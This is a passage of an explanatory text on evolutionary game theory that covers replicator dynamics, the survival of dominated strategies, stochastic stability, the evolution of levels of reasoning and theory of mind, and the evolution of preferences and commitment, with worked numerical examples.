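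Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if a small group of mutants can't invade a population that uses it. Write u(s, t) for the payoff of strategy s against strategy t. Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy t, one of these holds:

- u(s, s) > u(t, s), so the mutant does worse against the residents.
- u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) > u(t, t), so the mutant does equally well against the residents but worse against other mutants.

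Playing hawk half the time passes the second test. Every strategy earns 0.5 against it, but against a mutant that plays hawk with probability p, it earns 2(p − ½)² more than the mutant earns against itself.

Hofbauer and Sigmund explain how these ideas relate to Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator dynamics, meaning that a population there stays there. But some rest points are not Nash equilibria. For example, a population made up entirely of doves stays that way only because it has no hawks to multiply. A rest point must be a Nash equilibrium if it is stable, meaning that small disturbances stay small. Any point that a population approaches after starting with every strategy present must also be a Nash equilibrium. A population at an evolutionarily stable strategy returns to it after a small disturbance.

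But some Nash equilibria are unstable. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives a game in which two players earn 1 each if both choose B and nothing otherwise. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, because a lone B player also earns nothing. But once there are a few B players, they sometimes meet each other and earn 1, so they spread.

Even the balance between hawks and doves is unstable if the contestants come from two separate populations, such as owners of territory and intruders. If owners are hawks slightly more than half the time, intruders do better as doves, which gives owners even more reason to be hawks. Selection ends with one population all hawks and the other all doves. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, a mixed equilibrium between two populations never attracts play from every nearby starting point.

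### Populations that never settle

In rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1, the replicator dynamics keeps the product of the three shares constant. A population that starts with half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors has a product of 1/32. At the equilibrium of a third each, the product is 1/27, so the population never reaches it. The population cycles forever, as rock gives way to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock. The three types of male side-blotched lizard replace one another in the same kind of cycle.

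If a loss lowers a strategy's payoff by more than a win raises it, the cycles grow, and each strategy in turn takes over almost the whole population. If a win has the larger effect, the cycles shrink towards equilibrium. With four strategies, simulations can also produce chaos.

The smugglers and border guards in Nash's mass-action argument are two populations with opposed interests. Under the replicator dynamics, the shares of each population at the three bridges keep moving around the equilibrium, at a distance that is constant by a suitable measure. Their long-run averages match the equilibrium proportions, but selection doesn't produce the stable frequencies Nash assumed.

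Changing the equation wouldn't solve the problem in general. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a 1996 theorem by Josef Hofbauer and Jeroen Swinkels about processes that always move a population towards better replies and respond continuously to changes in the payoffs. Each such process fails to reach equilibrium in some games.

### How a dominated strategy survives

The replicator dynamics removes dominated strategies even while a population is cycling, because the proof doesn't depend on where the population is. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, found that this result is fragile. They considered every process that meets four conditions:

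- Small changes in payoffs or shares cause only small changes in how the population moves.
- Whenever the population is changing, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow faster.
- The population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium.
- If an unused strategy is a best response, some players start using it.

They proved that for every such process there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points.

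One of their examples is rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −2, plus a fourth strategy they call a "feeble twin" of scissors. The twin wins and loses exactly when scissors does but always earns slightly less, say, 0.1 less. Players occasionally consider another strategy at random and switch with a probability proportional to how much more it currently earns than their own.

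When nearly everyone plays paper, scissors earns 1, the twin earns 0.9 and paper earns 0. Paper players therefore switch to the twin almost as often as to scissors. Twin players would gain only 0.1 by switching to scissors, so they switch at a ninth of the rate at which paper players switch to the twin. Later, rock spreads and players abandon both scissors and the twin. Then paper returns, and its players start switching to the twin again before the slow movement from the twin to scissors has eliminated it.

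The twin can survive even when it earns much less than scissors. In Hofbauer and Sandholm's calculations, its share repeatedly reaches at least 10 per cent when it earns up to 0.31 less than scissors, and at least 1 per cent when it earns up to 0.66 less. If players instead compare a new strategy with the population's average payoff, those limits fall to 0.14 and 0.22.

Imitators would eliminate the twin because they can find it only by meeting someone who uses it, so fewer adopt it as it becomes rare. But in another of Hofbauer and Sandholm's examples, a slightly feeble twin survives when players give 90 per cent weight to the imitation rule and only 10 per cent to choosing directly from the full list of strategies.

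The twin survives only because the population keeps cycling. If the population settled down, payoffs would stop changing and even this crude rule would remove the twin. The theorem shows that each process fails in some game, but not that failure is common. Hofbauer and Sandholm accept that nobody would knowingly play a dominated strategy, but argue that players in a large, complicated game may be unable to make the comparisons needed to recognise one.

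### When selection does remove it

Samuelson and Zhang (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*, showed that if strategies with higher payoffs always have higher percentage growth rates, any strategy strictly dominated by another single strategy will disappear. The proof is the same as for the replicator equation, with growth rates in place of payoffs.

This condition isn't enough when only a mixture dominates the strategy. Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, explains why with a construction to which we add specific details here. One type of animal finds 9 units of food in wet years and 1 in dry years, a second type finds 1 and 9, and a third always finds 4.9. An equal mixture of the first two strategies always yields 5, so it strictly dominates the third. But suppose growth is proportional to the square root of food, and wet and dry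 years alternate. The first two types then grow at an average rate of 2, while the third grows at about 2.2 and takes over. An animal that divided its own time between the first two strategies would do better still, but selection can't favour it because no such type is in the population.

Samuelson and Zhang therefore used a stronger condition, which requires the growth rates of mixtures to follow their payoffs too. In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) found a weaker condition that is sufficient and essentially necessary. When growth depends only on an animal's own payoff, their condition means that each extra unit of payoff must add at least as much growth as the one before. Food often has the opposite effect, because a starving animal gains more from a meal than a well-fed one does.

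Imitation can also violate Samuelson and Zhang's condition. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, consider people who ask a random person which strategy that person uses and, if it matches their own, ask one more person. If they hear about a different strategy, they switch to it with a probability proportional to its payoff. Users of the common strategy are more likely to need the second try, which gives them more chances to hear about the rare one. If one strategy always pays 10 and the other always pays 8, a third of the population still uses the worse one in the long run.

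The worse strategy survives in this two-strategy game, even without cycles, because people never compare the new payoff with their own. If they did, it would vanish. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that in games where play cycles, a worse strategy could survive even if people made that comparison.

### Rare mistakes and the stag hunt

When a game has several stable equilibria, the replicator dynamics leads to one or another depending on where the population starts. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately H. Peyton Young, showed that rare mistakes can determine which equilibrium is selected over very long periods.

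Their result applies to the stag hunt. Ten villagers hunt in random pairs each year. Hunting hares earns a villager 3 whatever their partner does, while hunting stags earns 4 if their partner does the same and nothing otherwise. Hunting stags is the better choice only if more than three quarters of the village does it. Suppose each villager makes the best response to the share of the village that hunted stags last year, but has a 1 per cent chance of doing the opposite by mistake.

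A village that hunts stags switches to hares if three people make a mistake in the same year, which happens about once in 8,800 years. Switching back requires eight people to make a mistake in the same year, which happens about once in 200 trillion years. The village therefore spends almost all its time hunting hares, and that share approaches 100 per cent as mistakes become rarer. Hunting hares, unlike hunting stags, is stochastically stable, meaning that its share of the time doesn't shrink to zero as the chance of a mistake does.

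Everyone would earn more if they all hunted stags, but hunting hares is safer. A hunter who thinks their partner is equally likely to hunt either expects 3 from hares and only 2 from stags. In a two-strategy game like this, mistakes favour the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave, even if everyone earns less there.

*Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* raises the possibility that a dominated strategy can change the outcome even if nobody plays it on purpose. Suppose villagers can also act as beaters, who always earn nothing but drive so many deer towards a stag-hunting partner that the partner earns 20. If two hare hunters become beaters by mistake, stag hunters earn 4 on average and the whole village switches to hunting stags. Two mistakes are now enough to move the village from hares to stags, while moving it back still takes three, so the village spends most of its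 time hunting stags if mistakes are rare enough.

These long-run results are of little use for predicting what large populations will do. In a village of 100, 26 people would have to make a mistake in the same year to end the stag hunt, and that would take more than 10^28 years on average to happen. In practice, a village that large will keep doing whatever it started with.

The outcome also depends on how people learn. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that imitation can lead to the richer equilibrium. Suppose the ten villagers copy whoever earned most last year. If two of them hunt a stag by mistake and happen to be paired, they earn 4 each, and everyone copies them. Hare hunting can then return only if at least one person in each of the five pairs makes a mistake, because any remaining pair of stag hunters would still earn the most.

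## Does selection favour players who model other minds?

The stag hunters reacted to last year's hunt or copied whoever had earned most, and none of them considered what the others were thinking. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others theory of mind. We might expect a villager with this ability to earn more. If ways of reasoning pass from parents to children, or from teachers to pupils, selection would then gradually produce the sophisticated players that game theory assumes.

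### Being right and being smart

*Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl 1991, a discussion paper published as a journal article in 1993) tested this idea in a model with two kinds of player. "Dumb" players inherit one action and always take it. "Smart" players come in levels. Level-1 players know how many dumb players there are and what those players do, and they take only actions that are a best response to some belief consistent with those facts. Level-2 players also know what level-1 players do, and so on. If several actions qualify, a smart player picks one by an inherited ranking. Selection among the types follows a version of the replicator dynamics.

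Stahl found that smart players don't take over, because "being right is just as good as being smart". In the traveller's dilemma, for example, selection removes the dumb players who claim anything but 2. Smart players of every level end up claiming 2, so they get the same payoff as the dumb players born to claim 2, and none of these types die out. The same holds in any game where the population's overall play settles down. If higher levels also take more resources to maintain, for instance because they need a larger brain, players above some level disappear.

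The dumb players in this model have an easy task because they always play the same game. Stahl considered what would happen if the game varied. With ten games and two actions in each, there are 1,024 possible rules that assign an action to every game, and a dumb player who inherits the right one does as well as anybody. With a hundred games there are about 10^30 rules, so it is much less likely that anyone is born with the right one. Stahl accepted that dumb players might die out if there were infinitely many games, but doubted that even then smarter players would always do better.

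### Selection among levels of reasoning

In *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (2009), Mohlin studied players who inherit a level of reasoning and use it in every game they play. Level 0 chooses at random. In the 2009 paper, players at higher levels know the relative numbers of players at each lower level. In the published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (2012), they expect everyone to be exactly one level below them, as in the guessing game. Mohlin reports that all but one of the 2009 results hold under either assumption. The share of players at each level changes according to the replicator dynamics, and the outcome depends on the game.

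In two-strategy coordination games, every level above 0 does equally well. A level-1 villager in the stag hunt expects half the village to hunt stags, so she hunts hares. A level-2 villager expects the others to hunt hares, so she does too, as does everyone at a higher level. Selection removes level 0 and leaves the other levels in their original proportions. According to *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run* (Nax and Newton, 2021), depth of reasoning doesn't change behaviour in the very long run either. If mistakes are rare, and those that lose more payoff are no more common than those that lose less, the village spends most of its time hunting hares.

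Different levels coexist in games like Hawk-Dove. In a version of the previous section's game, two hawks lose 3 each when they fight, instead of 1. If a share h of all play is hawkish, a hawk earns 2 − 5h and a dove earns 1 − h, so the two do equally well when h is a quarter. Level 0 plays hawk half the time. Level 1 best-responds to level 0 by playing dove, and level 2 best-responds to level 1 by playing hawk.

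If a third of the population starts at each level, half of all play is hawkish, so level 1 earns 0.5, level 0 earns nothing and level 2 loses 0.5. Level 1 spreads until only a quarter of play is hawkish. All three levels then earn 0.75, and selection stops. The population is now about 62 per cent level 1, 27 per cent level 0 and 11 per cent level 2. The deepest reasoners are the rarest because they played as if everyone else were at level 1, when many were not. If nearly everyone had started at level 1, level 2 would have spread instead.

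Higher-level players win in games where it helps to reason one step further than the opponent. In the traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 100, the best responses to random claims are 96 and 97. If level-1 players claim 96, then level-2 players claim 95, level-3 players claim 94, and so on. Mohlin proved that the highest levels take over in such games if players can't tell what level an opponent is. Everyone then earns less, since players get 95 each in a population at level 2 but only 47 each at level 50. From level 95 onwards everyone claims 2, so reasoning further brings no advantage.

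Selection may also have to reach equilibrium play one step at a time. A player who made the equilibrium claim of 2 among level-2 players would earn 4, while the level-2 players would earn 95 from each other. Mohlin found that a population can keep out equilibrium players in this way as long as its highest level of reasoning is not too high.

The highest levels can lose their advantage if players recognise opponents who think less deeply than they do. Suppose there are only levels 1 and 2, and that two players of the same level recognise each other and play the equilibrium, which gives them 2 each. A level-1 player doesn't recognise a level-2 opponent and claims 96. The opponent claims 95, so the level-1 player gets 93 and the level-2 player gets 97. Each level does better against the other than against itself, so the population settles at about 49 per cent level 1 and 51 per cent level 2.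 Level-1 players survive because their naivety stops the pair from undercutting each other down to 2. Mohlin found similar results under two alternative assumptions about how players of the same level treat each other.

Mohlin left the cost of thinking out of the model. Including it would strengthen the position of the lower levels.

### Competition and coordination over many rounds

Mohlin's players meet once and learn nothing about each other. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated players who meet repeatedly and learn as they play. A player of depth 0 tracks how often the opponent has chosen each action. A player of depth 1 assumes the opponent is doing this and tries to infer what the opponent now expects. A player of depth 2 must also work out whether the opponent's depth is 0 or 1, and so on up to depth 4.

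Players of every pair of depths played two games for 512 rounds. One was hide and seek, also called matching pennies. The other was the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which choice is better. Devaine and colleagues ran each match 500 times and put the average payoffs into the replicator equation.

In hide and seek, the deeper reasoner won every pairing. Players at depth 0 died out first, followed by those at depths 1, 2 and 3, leaving only depth 4. But the deeper player's gains shrank as the difference in depth grew, because a deeper player has more possible opponents to tell apart and predicts each of them less accurately.

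In the battle of the sexes, being predictable does no harm, because both players gain when one correctly anticipates the other. Two players of depth 0 failed to coordinate, as did two of depth 1, but two of depth 2 succeeded even though each was wrong about the other. One came to believe that its partner was of depth 0, while the partner believed that the first player was of depth 1, so they behaved like players of different depths. Players of depth 3 or 4 did no better than those of depth 2. Selection led to a population with one third of players at depth 1 and two thirds at depth 2.

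When players met both games, those with depth 4 dominated as long as hide and seek was common enough. Once the share of coordination games passed a threshold, most players had depth 1 or 2. This threshold was lower when players had longer to learn about each other. Players with depth 0 survived only if each game lasted a single round.

Devaine and colleagues then added players who always follow a Nash equilibrium, and players who repeat whatever has worked well. The equilibrium players were not evolutionarily stable at any mixture of the two games. They only break even in hide and seek, as in rock-paper-scissors, while deeper reasoners beat shallower ones. The players who repeated what had worked well died out if games lasted more than about eight rounds.

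These results seem to conflict with Stahl's, but the games differ. A player who always claims 2 in the traveller's dilemma can be right indefinitely, while one who always hides in the same place in hide and seek is right only until the seeker notices.

Coordination is only one kind of cooperation. Devaine and colleagues point out that all their players would defect in the prisoner's dilemma, regardless of depth, because defection is dominant. When the same players meet repeatedly, intelligence may be more useful. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) used artificial neural networks as players and found that dilemmas of cooperation can select for greater cognitive ability, and that intelligent strategies can select for still more intelligence. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues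 (2025) designed a player that cooperates with others if it infers that they are like itself, and found that cooperation emerged in evolutionary simulations. So the limit at depth 2 probably applies to games in which players only need to match each other, not to cooperation in general.

### New situations

The case that selection favours modelling other minds is strongest when the game keeps changing. Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, the working version of a 2016 article, studied players who know their own preferences but not those of others. The players take turns and see earlier moves. The order of moves stays the same, but chance decides in each game which outcomes the moves lead to, and new outcomes keep becoming possible.

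Suppose Ann moves first and Bob second. If Ann goes left, Bob's choice gives her either 9 or 2. If she goes right, his choice gives her either 6 or 4. She should go left if Bob prefers the outcome where she gets 9 to the one where she gets 2, and right if he doesn't.

A naive Ann treats every new game as unfamiliar and looks only at her own payoffs. She might go left because her average payoff there is higher, 5.5 against 5. If Bob is equally likely to prefer either outcome in each pair, going left is a mistake half the time. A sophisticated Ann has seen people in Bob's role choose between the same two outcomes in other games, and uses what she learned to predict his choice. If she knows all Bob's preferences, she averages 7 in games like this one, 1.5 more than naive Ann.

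The sophisticated player has far less to learn than the naive one. With 100 outcomes, Bob can face 4,950 pairs of outcomes, but there are 100 million ways to assign outcomes to the four ends of the game. Suppose that whenever there are m outcomes, people play m² games before the next outcome arrives. By the time there are 100 outcomes, they have played about 340,000 games, or nearly 70 for every pair, but a naive Ann has met at most one in 300 of the possible games.

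More generally, Robalino and Robson let people play m^α games before the next outcome arrives, so a higher α means that novelty arrives more slowly. If A is the number of actions available at each move, sophisticated players take over when

1 < α < A² − 1

With two actions, α must lie between 1 and 3. Each new outcome creates about m new pairs, so if α is below 1, even sophisticated players can't learn them fast enough. A two-move game with two actions has m⁴ possible versions, and by the time there are m outcomes, people have played at most about m^(α+1) of them. Almost every game is therefore new to naive first movers if α is below 3. If α is above 3, they have already played most of the games, and their experience may serve them just as well as Ann's knowledge of Bob. In longer games, the naive first mover has more combinations to learn, so the upper limit rises while the lower limit stays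 at 1.

Sophisticated players still take over within this range if the effort of modelling others slightly reduces their payoffs. Suppose keeping track of Bob's preferences takes 0.1 off Ann's payoff in every game. Knowing them gains her 1.5 on average in games like the example, so she comes out ahead if such games make up more than about 7 per cent of all the games she plays. Her approach may even take less effort than a naive player's, because a naive player has to remember whole games to benefit from experience, while she only has to remember pairs of outcomes.

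This also answers Stahl's point about lucky players. After any series of games, we can find a naive rule that would have got them all right, but nobody could have picked it without knowing which games were coming. Robalino and Robson prove that each naive rule in their population keeps getting a share of new games wrong.

Several assumptions help sophisticated players to win:

- Naive players carry nothing over from one game to another. They may learn perfectly after meeting a game once, but they can't generalise from similar games.
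- Everyone takes a dominant action when one is available, so Bob's choices reveal his preferences. This is reasonable in a large population with random pairings, where one person gains nothing by misleading future partners.
- Everyone in Bob's role has the same preferences, and these don't change.
- Some players who use their knowledge correctly are there from the start.

The first assumption matters most. The theorem doesn't cover players who fall between the two types, such as one who notices that people usually avoid a certain kind of outcome but doesn't think about their preferences. Qi and Vul's *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* did compare players who infer others' attitudes with rivals that included other kinds of learner. According to a later review of this research, the players with theory of mind dominated when the game was uncertain.

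Robalino and Robson's sophisticated players don't have to think consciously about other minds. They could be "zombies", in the philosophers' sense of beings that behave like us but have no inner experience, as long as they use what they have seen of others' choices to pick the right action. This is still as-if play, but unlike an inherited habit, it carries over to games they have never played.

Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017), in *Applying "Theory of Mind"*, tested whether people can do this. Volunteers played a game like Ann and Bob's many times, each time with a random partner and four randomly drawn outcomes. All the second movers had the same preferences, which the first movers didn't know but could learn from a record of past games.

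A first mover who learns only from whole games should improve only when a game comes up again. One who learns second movers' preferences should also do better in a new game if she has already seen how they choose between its outcomes. A still more sophisticated player who had seen second movers choose outcome A over B and B over C could infer that they would choose A over C.

First movers learned the other players' preferences better than learning from rewards alone could explain, but they gave too much weight to their own games and neglected what they could have learned from other pairs. Those who reported fewer autistic traits in a questionnaire tended to learn better, which suggests that the task draws on what psychologists mean by theory of mind. The experiment shows that people can learn others' preferences, to varying degrees, but it can't show that this ability evolved because it helped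 in new situations.

### Optimists in the centipede game

Reasoning about others can also go wrong. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, simulated a population in which players make mistakes when they reason. They used a version of the centipede game in which the pot doubles at every move and whoever stops takes 80 per cent:

| Who stops | Ann gets | Bob gets |
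|---|---|---|
| Ann, at move 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Bob, at move 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Ann, at move 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Bob, at move 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody | 6.40 | 1.60 |

Suppose everyone plays both roles equally often, stopping at move 3 as Ann and at move 4 as Bob. Each player then averages 1 a game. A player who instead stops at move 2 as Bob averages 1.2, so this strategy spreads. Players who also stop at move 1 as Ann can then spread. In the end everyone stops at move 1 and averages only 0.25. Earlier models in which players didn't reason gave the same result when selection was strong.

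Lenaerts and colleagues let players inherit an initial belief about when people stop and a depth of reasoning from 0 to 4. Suppose Ann believes that people stop at move 3, and her depth is 2. She thinks Bob shares her belief but has a depth of 1, so she expects him to stop one move earlier, at move 2. She therefore plans to stop at move 1. At each step of reasoning, she may err by one move in either direction, and her later steps build on the error.

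The researchers chose the error rate, about 19 per cent, and the strength of selection that best matched how people had played in experiments. With these values, depth 2 was the most common and depths above 3 were the rarest, even though reasoning carried no penalty. Most players were optimists, meaning they initially believed that people stop later than they themselves ended up stopping.

When selection was very strong, a population of players who believed that nobody would stop, and who reasoned to depth 3, could resist every invader. They usually stopped about halfway through the game. Against players who always stop at once, these optimists lost from any starting point if the error rate was 6 per cent or less, but won from most starting points if it was above 12 per cent. Errors make the moment at which people stop less predictable, so it is harder to profit by stopping just before them.

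Whether optimism succeeds also depends on the model's details. In the version that fitted the experiments best, players kept their earlier conclusion if stopping one move sooner would gain them nothing. Under two other ways of reasoning, strong selection led everyone to stop immediately. Selection also favoured early stopping when the pot stayed the same size and only its division changed, because players then had less to gain by waiting.

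Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, let players who made different kinds of error compete in a six-move version. Some erred at random, some towards stopping early and some towards stopping late. They also competed with players who always stopped at once and players who aimed for their own highest payoff without considering what their partner would do.

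With an error rate of about 19 per cent and strong selection, the whole population became level-1 reasoners who erred towards stopping late. With an error rate of about 6 per cent, players with this bias still made up more than 60 per cent of the population, and level 2 was the most common level. With weaker selection and the higher error rate, the biased level-1 players could coexist with players who didn't reason at all, in a ratio of about three to two. Players who always stopped at once almost disappeared. The bias brought little benefit in a four-move game and more in an eight-move game, where the pot grows much larger. When errors became too frequent, any reasoning did more harm than good.

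The optimists in the centipede models beat players who reasoned too much or not at all, but neither model includes a player who knows how often others stop at each move. That player wouldn't need optimism and could choose the most profitable time to stop. When Mohlin added such well-informed players to a population whose members couldn't recognise each other's types, overall behaviour moved to a Nash equilibrium.

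### Novelty, competition and cost

The models disagree mainly because they differ in how often a simple habit fails. Compared with a player who follows a habit, one who models other minds does better if

share of games in which the habit fails × average gain in those games > cost of modelling others

In Stahl's fixed game, selection eventually leaves only habits that work. The left-hand side then falls to zero, so even a tiny disadvantage from thinking outweighs it. Habits keep failing in hide and seek because opponents adapt to them, and in Robalino and Robson's model because new outcomes keep arriving. In the battle of the sexes, players of depth 2 already coordinate well, so a deeper player gains almost nothing. In the centipede game, deeper reasoning is itself a disadvantage because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

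Competition therefore rewards understanding only in some markets. A baker who already charges the right price, in a town where costs, customers and rivals don't change, gains nothing by working out why it is right. But if a supermarket opens across the road, a baker who can predict how its manager will respond to a price cut has an advantage.

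## Can a player gain by not maximising its own payoff?

The supermarket's manager can also gain by being predictable. If the baker is sure she will fight any price cut, whatever it costs the supermarket, he may not cut his prices.

### A firm that insists on making too much

The two firms in the earlier example have no costs and face a price of 12 minus their total output. Expanding from 4 units to 6 lowered one firm's profit when its rival kept making 4. But if the rival knows beforehand that the firm will make 6 whatever happens, the rival's best response is to make 3, and the firm earns 18.

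| | Firm makes | Rival makes | Price | Firm earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Firm insists on 6 and rival knows | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Firm insists on 6 and rival doesn't know | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Both insist on 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the rival has settled on 3, the firm's best response is to cut back from 6 to 4.5, which would earn it 20.25. But a rival who expected that would not have settled on 3. The firm therefore gains from planning to make 6 only if it can't go back on the plan, or doesn't want to.

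Game theorists call this a commitment, a binding restriction on one's own later choices, made to change what others do. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea central to the study of conflict in 1960. He argued that people can strengthen their position by giving up options, as long as the other side knows they have done so. For example, they can sign a contract with a heavy penalty for breaking it.

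The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions can have the same effect. Suppose a thief takes something worth 100 from you, and getting it back would cost you 200. If you care only about money, you will let it go, and a thief who knows this has nothing to fear. If the thief can see that you would spend the 200 out of anger, he may leave you alone, and you never have to spend it. Similarly, someone with a conscience can attract business partners who would avoid a person who keeps promises only when it benefits them.

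### Preferences guide play and payoffs guide selection

Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari turned this idea into an evolutionary model in 1992. In their method, now called the indirect evolutionary approach, people inherit preferences instead of strategies. They choose whatever best satisfies those preferences, but how fast a preference spreads depends only on the material payoff it brings, such as money or offspring.

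Suppose some players in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 get extra satisfaction, worth 3, when both sides cooperate. They value mutual cooperation at 6 rather than its payoff of 3, so they would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one for 5, but they still defect against a defector. Ao and Wu (2026) call players with such preferences conditional cooperators in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*.

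If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, two conditional cooperators can safely cooperate and earn 3 each. Every other pair defects and earns 1 each. Conditional cooperators therefore earn more on average than selfish players, so they spread.

If preferences are hidden, a conditional cooperator cooperates only when she thinks her partner is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate too. Suppose 60 per cent of the population are conditional cooperators and all of them cooperate. They earn 1.8 on average and selfish players earn 3.4, so selfish players spread. Once conditional cooperators fall below half, they stop cooperating, and everyone earns 1. Their preferences may survive but no longer affect behaviour.

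### Why some distortion nearly always pays

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved a much more general result and used it to challenge Alchian's and Friedman's defence of profit maximisation. They studied games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as a quantity or a price, and can see one another's preferences. In almost every such game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences, some amount of distortion raises the player's actual payoff. Selection therefore doesn't lead to a population of payoff maximisers.

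The proof compares two effects. Suppose the head of one firm is overconfident and expects the price to be 0.3 higher than it will be. She makes 4.2 units instead of 4, and her rival, who can see that she is overconfident, makes 3.9.

- The direct effect is what she loses by making the wrong amount. If her rival had stayed at 4, she would have earned 15.96, a loss of 0.04.
- The indirect effect is what she gains because her rival makes less. The price is 0.1 higher, which on 4.2 units brings in 0.42.

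She ends up with 16.38 instead of 16. The direct loss is tiny because profit hardly changes close to its maximum. If we halve her mistake, the direct loss falls to a quarter but the indirect gain falls only to about half. A small enough distortion in the right direction therefore raises her profit, unless the rival doesn't respond to it or the response doesn't affect her profit. In this game the right direction is overconfidence, because underconfidence would lead the rival to produce more.

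Against a rival who has no bias, the best error is to overestimate the price by 3. The overconfident head then makes 6 units and earns 18. She needs no contract to commit her to 6 units, because she believes that amount is the most profitable. But selection acts on both firms. Heifetz and colleagues give a formula for the bias that selection leads to in a duopoly of this type, and with our numbers each firm overestimates the price by 2.4. Each then makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52. Both would earn more if neither were biased, but if only one firm lost its bias, that firm would earn only 10.24.

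The theorem also applies to delegation. Shareholders who care only about profit can hire a manager and base her bonus on profit plus 3 for every unit sold. She will make the same choices as the overconfident head, and the shareholders will gain if the rival knows how her bonus is calculated.

Heifetz and colleagues' method doesn't cover games in which players choose from a few discrete actions, because a slight change in preferences may not change anyone's choice. It also requires equilibria in which players don't randomise, so it doesn't apply to rock-paper-scissors.

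### How much do others need to see?

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, compared populations in which players always, sometimes or never see their opponents' preferences. If players always see these preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other outcome gives a higher total payoff. A stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game if players never see them. Selection therefore still leads to as-if play when preferences are hidden.

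The efficiency result depends on what Arthur Robson called a secret handshake in 1990. Suppose everyone chooses B in the game where two players get 10 each if both choose A and 1 each if both choose B. Then a few newcomers arrive who can recognise one another, and they choose A among themselves and B with everyone else. They earn 10 when they meet each other and 1 when they meet residents, while residents always earn 1. B is therefore not stable, because the newcomers earn more on average and spread.

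This seems to contradict the overconfident duopoly, where selection leaves each firm with a profit of 11.52. Total profit is highest when each firm produces 3 units and earns 18. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton point out that models like the duopoly allow only a narrow range of preferences, while Dekel and colleagues allow every possible preference. A newcomer with more unusual preferences could invade the duopoly by producing 4.8 units against overconfident firms and 3 against firms like itself.

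Visibility is usually somewhere between the two extremes. Suppose the rival finds out about the firm's plan only half the time and otherwise makes 4. Insisting on 6 earns an average of 15, which is less than the 16 from ordinary profit maximisation. Insisting on 4.5 earns 16.875 when the rival knows and 15.75 when it doesn't, for an average of about 16.3. In this example, some small commitment raises average profit however rarely the rival finds out, although the gain becomes negligible as that chance approaches zero. Heifetz and colleagues similarly found that payoff maximisers don't take over their duopoly when each firm gets only a noisy signal of the other's bias.

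However, a rare signal can have a different effect from a poor one. Dekel and colleagues found that even a small chance of seeing an opponent's preferences perfectly can make some equilibria unstable. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that if the signal contains almost no information, every strict equilibrium (one in which any player who departs from it alone does worse) is stable, no matter how often players receive the signal. Dekel and colleagues' finding therefore applies when people occasionally reveal exactly what they want, but not when they constantly give faint, unreliable hints.

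### Meeting one's own kind

Unselfish preferences can also spread when nobody can see them, if players meet others like themselves more often than they would by chance. This may happen because people stay near their relatives or learn their values from neighbours. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each player meets her own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. A rare cooperator among defectors earns 3r, while the defectors earn about 1. A rare defector among cooperators earns 5 − 4r, while the cooperators earn about 3. Cooperators can therefore invade if r is above a third, and they take over completely if r is above a half.

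Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2013 that selection in such populations favours players who care partly about their own payoff and partly about what they would earn if everyone acted as they do. The weight on the second part matches how much more often than chance players meet others with the same preferences. If meetings are random, that weight is zero and selection favours selfish preferences, as in Dekel and colleagues' case of hidden preferences.

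If players choose their partners, their preferences affect whom they meet as well as what they do. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that in this case neither selfish preferences nor preferences for the highest joint payoff are sure to prevail.

### Mimics

A visible conscience benefits its owner, so a selfish player can gain by faking one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player who passes for a conditional cooperator gets a payoff of 5 from each real one. Frank recognised this problem, and Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson have argued that it undermines any model that simply assumes preferences are visible. Signals such as blushes and angry looks are themselves products of evolution, and once a signal brings benefits, mimics will start to copy it.

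*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models skill at deception evolving together with preferences. Each player has a level of cognitive skill, and higher levels require more resources. When players of different levels meet, the more skilled one has some chance of deceiving the other. A deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If neither is deceived, the players see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium given those preferences.

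Heller and Mohlin found that in almost all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable. In games where players can punish one another, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when

gain from cheating < effective cost of deception

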